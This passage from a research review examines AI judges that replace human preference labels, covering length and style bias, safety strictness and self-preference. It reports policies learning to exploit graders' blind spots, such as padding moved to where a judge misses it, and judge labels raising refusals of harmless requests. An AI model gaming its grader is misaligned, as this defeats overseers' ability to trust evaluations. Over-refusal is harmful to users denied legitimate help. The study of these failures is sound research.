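| Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |

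On average, a judge that read every answer did no better than a rule that ignored the answers' content. The GPT-4o labels did lead to a truthfulness score 4.7 points higher. The original labels did not come from people. If they had, a developer might have taken this gain as a sign that the raters had mistakenly rewarded falsehoods.

The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse on AlpacaEval 2, the main exception to the otherwise similar results. In this test, a language model compares answers and a correction penalizes length. The model's answers to the test's prompts were around 200 characters (perhaps 35 words) longer than those of the model trained with the rule. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o's preference for longer answers is the likely cause.

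The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels might have written longer answers than the rule's policy even if GPT-4o had ignored length completely. In the study's data, the larger Qwen model's answers averaged 709 tokens and the smaller one's 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The rule chose the larger model's answers, so it favored shorter answers on average. Reversing some of its labels, even at random, would weaken that preference. If GPT-4o had reversed a random fifth of them, the chosen answers would have been about 41 tokens shorter than the rejected ones instead of 67.

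The original Tülu 3 preference data are also evidence against a large length bias in GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored answers from many strong models, and the developers paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The chosen answers averaged 443.9 tokens and the rejected ones 441.3. However, a few very long rejected answers could raise that second average and hide a preference for longer answers in typical pairs.

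Even a small preference can have a large effect if it is consistent. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 such sections per answer to 81.1, and in some answers it turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three sections, the average rose only to 6.1. A judge that chose a slightly longer answer in almost every pair could therefore lengthen a policy's answers far more than the average difference between chosen and rejected answers would suggest.

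## Style, tone and the judge's own standards

Besides length, a judge may differ from the people it replaces in how it weighs formatting, tone, admissions of uncertainty, refusals and factual mistakes. Here too, the most useful studies collect verdicts from judges and people on the same pairs.

### Visitors and GPT-4-Turbo on the same pairs

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of 32 language models with the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors on 5,240 single-turn pairs of answers, excluding ties. To find out what drove the choices, they described every answer by 29 properties, from politeness to the number of severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo assessed every property except length.

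For each pair, $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of property $i$, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. A logistic regression then predicts the choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{29} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

The value $\sigma(\alpha_i)$ is the probability that an answer wins if it has more of property $i$ and is otherwise equal. At 50%, the property makes no difference.

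When the visitors asked for advice or expressed an opinion, good formatting was among their three most preferred properties. It was never among GPT-4-Turbo's top three in the nine groups of prompts that Li, Zhou and colleagues show in detail. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers also chose answers with lists slightly more often than the simulated annotators did. Neither comparison suggests that these early judges favored formatting more than people did. But the rankings don't show how strong a preference is, and GPT-4-Turbo's preferences for the properties it liked tended to be much stronger than the visitors'.

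Differences in tone preferences depended on the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo ranked an authoritative tone among its top three properties for unsafe requests but persuasiveness among its bottom three in three other prompt groups. Visitors ranked politeness among their bottom three in three groups. These rankings don't show a general preference for confidence in either GPT-4-Turbo or the visitors.

Visitors and GPT-4-Turbo differed more clearly on admissions of limits. Visitors put these among their bottom three in all nine groups, while GPT-4-Turbo did so in only two. Devanathan and colleagues probably used the same 5,240 conversations, and the visitors' dislike may explain why, of their policies, only the one trained on visitors' labels invented a location for the White House. If votes penalize answers that admit a limit, a policy can learn to answer anyway. Visitors may well have meant those votes,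 since people who ask a question usually want an answer. The invention would then come from the raters' preference, not from a mistake in their votes.

Visitors also favored answers that supported their opinions, a form of sycophancy, whereas GPT-4-Turbo gave more weight to correcting a user's mistakes.

### The weight of factual mistakes

Li, Zhou and colleagues sorted errors by severity and averaged the results over all kinds of prompts:

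| Probability that the answer with fewer errors wins, all else equal | Minor errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest of the other 31 judges | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

GPT-4-Turbo seems to penalize severe errors much more than visitors do. However, it also labeled which answers contained errors. If it labeled a true statement as false, it would probably also mark the answer down for that statement when judging, while a visitor would not. Four of the researchers checked a sample of its error annotations and agreed with 85% of them.

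Noise could also account for the gap. If visitors cared about severe errors exactly as much as GPT-4-Turbo, but a random quarter of their votes were flipped, their 76% would fall to about 63%, which is what the regression found. Noise is a poor explanation for the difference over admissions of limits, because random flips weaken all preferences without changing their order.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) are more critical of judges in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They asked the judges for an overall preference and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the tested models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. The pattern was similar for all four judges.

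Style may still not have decided the verdicts, because the judge gave both scores and may have praised the style of whichever answer it already preferred. Feuer and colleagues therefore also altered one model's answers and measured how much its score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. Getting one important fact wrong lowered it by only 13%, and bland, repetitive wording lowered it by 8%.

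GPT-4o-mini penalized sarcasm more heavily than a false statement. But the experiment includes no human verdicts on the altered answers, and people might also penalize sarcasm and overlook the false statement. A judge that is too lenient about mistakes can still be stricter about them than the human raters it replaces.

In rankings of eight models, people's votes followed correctness more closely than the judge's verdicts did. The ranking from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. The judge's ranking on Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. This is weak evidence, because with only eight models and different prompts, the difference could be chance.

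### Newer judges

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators on 27,734 pairs of answers from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The researchers trained a small neural network to find 32 recurring differences between answers, rather than choosing features in advance. GPT-5.1 described each difference in words, and another model tested the descriptions on further pairs, where 18 passed. A regression then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's win rate, with length held constant.

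All three judges favored answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down answers that took a personal stance without mentioning an AI's limitations. Relabeling with Claude might therefore produce a policy that adds more disclaimers about being an AI but treats open questions as more settled.

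The judges also gave more credit than people did for responding to emotions rather than framing a situation as a chance for personal growth. The gap was at least 7 percentage points.

On Reddit posts asking for academic advice, GPT-5.1 tended to prefer longer, more formal answers, while Reddit users tended to prefer shorter, more casual ones. Across academic and legal advice, it agreed with the users on about 30% of pairs, compared with roughly 70% in the main data. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so Reddit preferences are probably a poor guide to what ordinary raters want.

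Wedgwood and colleagues removed prompts with one correct answer, so these results are about taste and standards and can't show whether newer judges handle factual mistakes better than people. The features predicted the judges' choices only modestly, scoring 0.61 to 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Language models seem to match human preferences more closely when they evaluate text than when they write it, according to *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024). If so, relabeling existing answers should introduce less of a model's own preferences into the data than having the model write new ones.

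### A failure that came with judge labels

Researchers at Tencent saw a policy get worse after training on a judge's labels. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, had ChatGPT compare answers to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, with nine answers for each prompt. The judge saw each pair in both orders and reasoned before scoring. When people checked 500 pairs from each main category, its accuracy varied greatly:

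| Accuracy of the judge's labels | Judge alone | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 48% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Open questions | 78% | not used |
| Other tasks | 57% | not used |
| All | 59% | 68% |

On multiple-choice questions, the judge did no better than a coin toss. It tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers, even when they were wrong.

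To check answers, ChatGPT extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with an answer key. A correct response beat a wrong one, and two wrong responses tied. The judge compared reasoning only when both responses were correct.

Li, Xiao and colleagues trained one policy on the judge's own labels and another with the answer checks. About 20 evaluators then assessed answers to 240 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They compared the answers in pairs and also marked whether each one was honest, harmless and helpful enough to be satisfactory:

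| Human evaluation | Satisfactory answers | Win ratio against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 62.9% | |
| Judge alone, middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Judge alone, late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| With answer checks, middle of training | 65.0% | 56.9% |

After training on the judge's own labels, the policy won more comparisons, but fewer of its answers were satisfactory. The researchers found that most of its wins came from better presentation of answers that had already been good enough, while the added detail introduced new mistakes. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave only that line, while the trained policy recited a long passage and added an inaccurate commentary on the poem.

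The drop from 62.9% to 58.3% is a net loss of only 11 prompts, so chance may explain part of it. Benchmark scores are firmer evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four benchmarks had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with the judge's own labels, but was still 47.3 with the answer checks.

With the checks, satisfaction with multiple-choice answers rose from 55% to 75%, but in mathematics it was 25% for all three models. The second policy also trained on an extra 1,000 prompts about harmful requests, which could have contributed to its higher overall satisfaction.

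An answer key showed that the judge had often chosen wrongly, so we can fairly call those labels errors. But Li, Xiao and colleagues trained no policy on human labels, so we don't know whether people would have avoided the failure. In their own comparisons, the evaluators also preferred the policy to the starting model, even though the policy gave fewer satisfactory answers, so human preference labels might have rewarded the same polished mistakes.

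### Strictness about safety

An answer key can settle a math problem, but not how cautious a chatbot should be. Suppose a user asks how to open a car door without the key. One answer explains how, and the other refuses and recommends a locksmith. Two raters can agree on all the facts, including how likely the user is to be a thief, and still choose differently. If the judge always picks the refusal, a policy trained on its labels will become less useful both to thieves and to people who have locked themselves out. Unless the instructions called for a refusal, the judge is replacing the human raters' standards with its own rather than correcting an error.

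People and AI judges apply different standards to unsafe or sensitive requests. For unsafe prompts, Chatbot Arena visitors put harmlessness among their three least preferred properties, but GPT-4-Turbo did not. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 6 percentage points less favorable than people to answers that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests. When a request was only potentially sensitive, Claude was stricter than people by about 4 points, while the other two judges were closer to people. The Chatbot Arena visitors were voting on answers to their own prompts, and other people affected by those answers might vote differently.

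Google's experiment left open whether the safer policy also refused more harmless requests. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, measured refusals of both kinds and recorded the reason for each label. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer fixed questions about every prompt and response, such as what the topic was, whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the response was a refusal. Eight written rules turned the answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

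1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict got the preference label. In one pair, the user asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertisements for lawyers. One response discussed them, and the other declined to analyze legal advertising. Because the topic was benign, the second response counted as an unjustified refusal under the rules, so the first got the label.

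Someone who rejects a label can look up whether the disagreement is over a mostly factual question, such as whether the user asked for instructions, or a question of values, such as whether a justified refusal should rank above partial compliance. An ordinary judge's verdict doesn't separate the two.

Lyu and Rahmani also had the same Llama model judge the responses directly, with a short description of each rule in its prompt and the same ranking of verdicts. It reversed 93 of 443 labels, or 21%, so sharing a written policy is not enough to produce the same labels. The researchers then used DPO to train Gemma 4 12B on each set, five times per set:

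| Share of requests refused | Rule-based labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones | 40.5% | 45.6% |
| Toxic requests | 85.0% | 84.8% |

The judge's labels led to more refusals of harmless requests without a detectable change in refusals of toxic ones. A stricter standard may still reduce harm in other cases. The researchers compared the judge with rules rather than with people, and they selected the pairs based on those rules. They counted refusals by looking for typical phrases near the start of each answer, which doesn't show whether the remaining answers were safe or useful.

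Strict labels can also result from misreading a prompt. Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's answers about 200 prompts with those of six human raters. In 43 cases, Llama answered that the user wanted step-by-step instructions when the raters' most common answer was no, and it never made the opposite mistake. On a sensitive topic, this misreading can cause a helpful response to be labeled harmful under the rules. A developer who sees only the final label can't tell such a mistake from a deliberately cautious standard.

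### Style that gives away the label

Judges can respond directly to formatting, as Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, citing *From Lists to Emojis* by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues. But a policy can learn a style from labels even if no one cared about the style. Curci and colleagues studied preference data made without a judge, in which one model wrote all the chosen answers and a smaller model wrote all the rejected ones.

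Suppose a feature such as bold type appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who sees only this feature and guesses when both answers are alike will identify the chosen answer with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold type in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, that is 80%.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on formatting features of answers to math word problems, excluding length. It scored 83% at telling chosen from rejected answers for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for chance. A policy can therefore satisfy many of the labels by copying the larger model's formatting, without learning to solve problems better.

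This seems to hurt training. On four benchmarks, a small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points from data with many generators and a judge, but lost 0.1 points from data with only two generators. Because the judge may explain some of that difference, the researchers also used nine generators without a judge, which beat the average result from two generators for three of the four models they trained. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. Geng and colleagues' comparison of a size rule with GPT-4o's labels couldn't show this effect, because it used the same two generators throughout.

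The same reasoning extends to relabeling. Suppose generators A and B use bold type in shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of their answers, and a labeler who ignores formatting prefers A's answer in a share $s$ of pairs. The answer with bold type then matches the label with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(2s-1)(p_A - p_B)$$

again counting ties as guesses. Let A use bold type in 90% of its answers and B in 30%. If noisy human raters prefer A's answers 55% of the time, bold type predicts their labels with 53% accuracy. If a more consistent judge prefers A's answers 80% of the time, the figure rises to 68%. The policy trained on the judge's labels may then use more bold type, although the judge ignored it. To show that the judge likes bold type, a researcher would have to add or remove it while keeping the rest of the answer the same.

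## Judges' preference for text like their own

A judge may also favor an answer because it resembles what the judge would have written. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge favors its own answers more than their quality warrants. This is hard to check because a strong model that picks its own answers over a weak model's 90% of the time may be right every time.

### Measuring bias against an outside standard

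To separate bias from merit, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use the verdicts of other models. Suppose model A compares its own answer with model B's. Let $\delta$ be the true lead of A's answer on the Bradley–Terry scale, and $b$ the bonus that A gives its own text. The DBG score is A's chance of choosing its own answer minus an unbiased "gold" judge's chance of choosing it, averaged over prompts:

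$$\mathrm{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Since nobody has an unbiased judge, Chen and colleagues use the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference verdict. They chose these judges from different model families than the tested models to avoid preference leakage, a judge's favoritism toward models trained on text from itself or a related model.

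Using gold judges' verdicts as a baseline can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers, even though the gap between its verdict and Llama's looks like self-preference.

The DBG score accurately measures Qwen's bias toward its own answers only if the gold judges don't favor those answers too. Suppose a judge and another model write equally good answers. The judge picks its own 60% of the time, and the gold judges pick that judge's answers 55% of the time because they like the same style. The DBG score is the difference, 5 points, but the real bias is 10. Chen and colleagues assume that the gold judges' biases are small or cancel out, but averaging their verdicts doesn't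 remove a bias they share.

They also had people judge the answers to 100 prompts, and the gold verdict matched the human verdict on 74. But both answers to each prompt came from Llama models, so this check couldn't show whether the gold judges favor one model family over another.

Human verdicts can also serve as the standard. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' verdicts with the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors. These are the results for GPT-4 on pairs that included one of its own answers:

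| | Visitor chose GPT-4's answer | Visitor chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chose its own answer | 1,852 | 160 |
| GPT-4 chose the other answer | 108 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them. Wataoka and colleagues measure the bias as the difference between these rates, 0.520. GPT-4's score was the highest of the eight models' scores, and three models had negative scores.

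This score has the same weakness as the verbosity score that Saito and colleagues used. The visitors preferred GPT-4's answers in 88% of these pairs, so there were few votes against GPT-4, and many of those could be mistakes. If visitors picked the worse answer in a random 7% of pairs, a perfect judge would also score about 0.52. GPT-4 chose its own answers in 89.9% of the pairs and the visitors chose them in 87.6%, so the bias is only 2.3 points by a measure like the DBG score, with the visitors as gold judges.

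### Judges that can't tell which answer is better

Chen and colleagues found that larger models had less self-preference. They measured it with the DBG score, which is how much more often a judge picks its own answers than those answers deserve to win. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. But a judge that chooses at random picks its own answers half the time. If those answers deserve to win only 8% of comparisons, its DBG score is 42 points even though it has no preference for its own text.

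Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and recorded how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability again. Only the difference counts as self-preference. These are some of the results on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions:

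| Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Left after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest model's verdicts were close to random, and the control removed all of its bias. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

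Among these Qwen models, the preference that remains after this control grows with model size, the opposite of the pattern in the DBG scores. Larger models may be better at recognizing their own text, or may prefer it more strongly. But the control only ensures that both answers were worse than the reference. A large model's losing answer may be nearly as good as the reference while the substitute is much worse, and the judge would then be right to treat them differently.

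### Recognition and authorship labels

Judges usually don't see who wrote an answer, so any bias toward their own text must come from the text itself. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) suggests that judges recognize their own writing. In the study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of people and the other models, saying in one test which was better and in another which it had written.

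GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy. The better a fine-tuned model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

The correlation between a model's ability to recognize its own text and its preference for that text doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which could raise both scores. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. Panickssery and colleagues see this as evidence against other explanations, but a general change in confidence could also produce the trend.

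They also tried telling the judges who had written each summary. On one of the two sets of articles, swapping the names made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer the summary wrongly labeled as their own.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a common list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections. The wording came from the list, so no model's writing style could influence the ratings. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

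The judge scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt described it as the judge's own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. The selection's actual source had no detectable effect. Relabeling normally avoids this problem because the prompt identifies answers only by a number or letter. The problem could still arise if a developer includes the models' names or an answer mentions its author.

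### Predictable text and shared style

Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges like predictable text, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the judge gives each token after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the judge was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model.

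The researchers grouped Chatbot Arena pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. Four of the six open models they tested favored the more predictable answer more strongly than Chatbot Arena's human voters did, and so did several Llama models. For four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. Self-preference may therefore be a side effect of a preference for predictable text.

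The visitors' weaker preference could partly reflect noise in their votes. The explanation is also untested for GPT-4, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. Chae and colleagues object that the judges in their experiment should have favored their own selections if familiarity mattered. But those judges all rated ready-made sentences from the same list, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether judges prefer predictable wording.

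Style also seems to affect this preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and Qwen's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. Common training data may make the two models' answers so similar that neither judge has much reason to prefer its own. It may also make both models better judges, which alone would lower the scores.

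### Judges that underrate themselves

Some judges favor other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair qualified if the average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' answers, in which the researchers designated one answer and counted how often the judge chose it both times:

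| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored others' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Judges that were better at spotting clearly superior answers weren't reliably fairer. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread when comparing models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher.

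The baseline corrects for judges that change their choice with the order of the answers, but not for judges that prefer a certain style. A judge that favors bulleted lists and also writes them will score high even if it responds only to the lists. The negative scores are uncertain too. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, Claude will seem to underrate its own.

Yang and colleagues had four judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority as the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking for reasoning before the verdict was less reliable and sometimes increased the bias slightly. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small network to pull the judges' ratings toward their consensus. On their own test prompts, self-ratings ranged from −21% to +56% before the correction and from −15% to +4% after it.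 They warn that a consensus keeps any bias that most judges share.

### Three kinds of preference data

Saito and colleagues argue that self-preference matters little in RLAIF because the judge always compares two answers from the same model. In AlpacaFarm, for example, GPT-4 judges pairs of answers from one LLaMA model. If GPT-4 gives a bonus only to text it wrote itself, neither answer gets one. Even if it gave LLaMA's answers a fixed bonus or penalty, both answers would get the same amount, which would cancel out in the Bradley–Terry model.

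A preference for predictable text would not cancel out, because two answers from the same model can differ in perplexity. Suppose a judge subtracts the logarithm of an answer's perplexity from its score. It then chooses the first of two equally good answers with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y_2)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y_1)+\mathrm{PPL}(y_2)}$$

When two answers have perplexities of 4 and 8, the judge chooses the more predictable one 67% of the time. The effect is probably weaker in practice, since answers from one model tend to resemble each other. Wataoka and colleagues used pairs from two different models, so they didn't directly test pairs from a single model.

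When AI verdicts replace human labels, a judge's preference for predictable text could look like fact-checking. The judge may mark down an odd invented detail because it is hard to predict, even if it can't tell that the detail is false. It may also leave a common misconception unpenalized because the wording is familiar.

Chatbot Arena is different because its answers come from many models, including GPT-4. If GPT-4 relabeled the pairs in the table above, it would reverse 160 votes in its own favor and 108 against itself, a net gain of 52. In a dataset with 20 equally common models, each model appears in 10% of pairs, so the same proportional shift would move about 0.2% of all labels toward the judge. The share could be larger if the judge also favors related models, as judges do in some studies that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites.

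Even so, training on the reversed labels can pass the judge's habits on to the policy. In one pair, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects. The user preferred the direct list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The user had made no factual mistake, so replacing their label with GPT-4's would reward an unnecessary disclaimer. The pair doesn't show whether GPT-4 chose the answer because it was in GPT-4's own style or because of the disclaimer, which it might also have favored in another model's answer.

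Self-preference should matter most when a dataset pairs human writing with model writing. In the news experiment, all three judges preferred their own summaries most strongly when a person had written the alternative, and they found these pairs the easiest to tell apart. When the judges rated summaries one at a time, they mostly scored human summaries below those of any model. Relabeling such data could therefore push a policy toward machine-like prose even if the judge had written none of the answers. But Panickssery and colleagues didn't have people rate the summaries, so the human ones may have been worse.

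## When the judge also grades the trained model

A policy trained on a judge's labels learns to produce outputs that the judge scores highly. If the developer then uses the same judge to check whether a fault has gone, the policy will probably pass even if the fault is still there. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes the training judge's score as "guaranteed to rise". A related model can give the same misleading result if it has similar preferences.

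### Vague padding and tidy padding

Suppose a policy trained on human labels answers 100 prompts, and careful readers find padding in 60 of the answers. In 40 of those, the padding is vague, such as "There are many factors to consider here". In the other 20, it is tidy, such as a bulleted list of key points that repeats the paragraph above it. The judge flags vague padding 90% of the time but tidy padding only 10%.

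The developer now relabels the training pairs with this judge. When one answer has vague padding and the other has tidy padding, the tidy one usually gets the label. When the choice is between tidy padding and none, the judge rarely objects to the padding. The retrained policy pads as often as before, but in a different way:

| Answers out of 100 | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on judge labels |
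|---|---|---|
| Vague padding | 40 | 5 |
| Tidy padding | 20 | 55 |
| Padding according to careful readers | 60 | 60 |
| Padding according to the judge | 38 | 10 |

If the judge flags the two kinds at rates $d_v$ and $d_t$, and the policy swaps vague padding for tidy padding in $m$ answers, the judge's count falls by

$$(d_v - d_t)\,m$$

which here is 0.8 × 35 = 28. A grader from another company would report the same drop if it had the same blind spot. One that flagged both kinds half the time would count 30 padded answers before and 30 after.

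Checking the judge against people before training would not have revealed the problem. The judge catches 63% of the padding that readers find in the first policy's answers, but only 17% in the second policy's. The rate drops because training has moved the padding to where the judge misses it.

Judges can lose accuracy in this way in real training runs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders, describes a weak judge that marked which criteria on a list medical answers met. Among criteria newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, yet judges working without the list still preferred the base model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. In tests with eight planted judge biases, policies learned to exploit six.

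Using a second model to grade the trained one doesn't always expose the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that some policies scored higher with the training judge but lower with a stronger one. They also found that other policies scored well with both the stronger judge and a benchmark's judge without giving better answers.

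In these experiments, the judge or a reward model scored new answers during training, so a policy could happen to produce something that scored well and then repeat it. With DPO on stored labels, a policy learns mainly from contrasts already in the pairs. Strict relabeling therefore offers fewer chances to exploit the judge, but tidy padding is common enough that it may well be in the data.

It is common to use the same model as the judge in training and as the grader afterward, as in AlpacaFarm's main comparison. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same version of GPT-4o to reward factual answers in training and to grade them on a benchmark. That evaluation is less circular because the judge compares each answer with a known correct one, although the paper warns that a less capable judge may accept a long wrong answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream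 Utility* (2026) trains some policies with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and grades them with GPT-OSS-120B. It calls the larger model an external grader, although the two belong to the same family.

### Gains from a stronger model

A better grade can also reflect a real improvement unrelated to human mistakes. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, distinguish three roles for a strong model. A teacher writes answers for the policy to imitate, a critic picks the better of two answers, and an evaluator compares the finished policy's answers with another model's.

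The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations with answers by GPT-3.5. They first fine-tuned several base models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 then provided preference labels for the remaining prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train the fine-tuned models on those labels. In a second version, they skipped the preference labels and fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

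GPT-4 also evaluated the policies, using the same prompt template as in training, by comparing their answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. Sharma and colleagues chose this overlap so that training would optimize exactly what the test measured. This should have given AI feedback its best chance of beating imitation.

GPT-4's feedback helped policies that had first been fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers. Their win rates rose by more than 10 percentage points in some cases, although Llama 7B gained much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this result for every base model. When GPT-4 had also written the answers for the first stage, its feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude wrote the answers, gave the feedback and graded the trained models.

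This study didn't relabel any human preferences, so GPT-4's feedback can't have helped by correcting them. The policies had learned from a weaker model, and feedback from a stronger one then made up for that. Something similar could be happening when a developer replaces human labels with GPT-4's and finds fewer invented facts.

Suppose raters compare two programs and can't tell which is more efficient. They guess, so their labels favor neither fast nor slow programs. A judge that can tell the difference adds information that the human labels lacked, and the policy improves. Many of the guesses were wrong, but they can't have taught the policy to write slow programs because they didn't favor either kind. The policy wrote slow programs because it had never learned to write faster ones.

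This also weakens the case for blaming the human labels when a fault in the model disappears after relabeling. If training the model to imitate the judge's answers would have removed the fault without any preference labels, its disappearance is not specific evidence against the raters.

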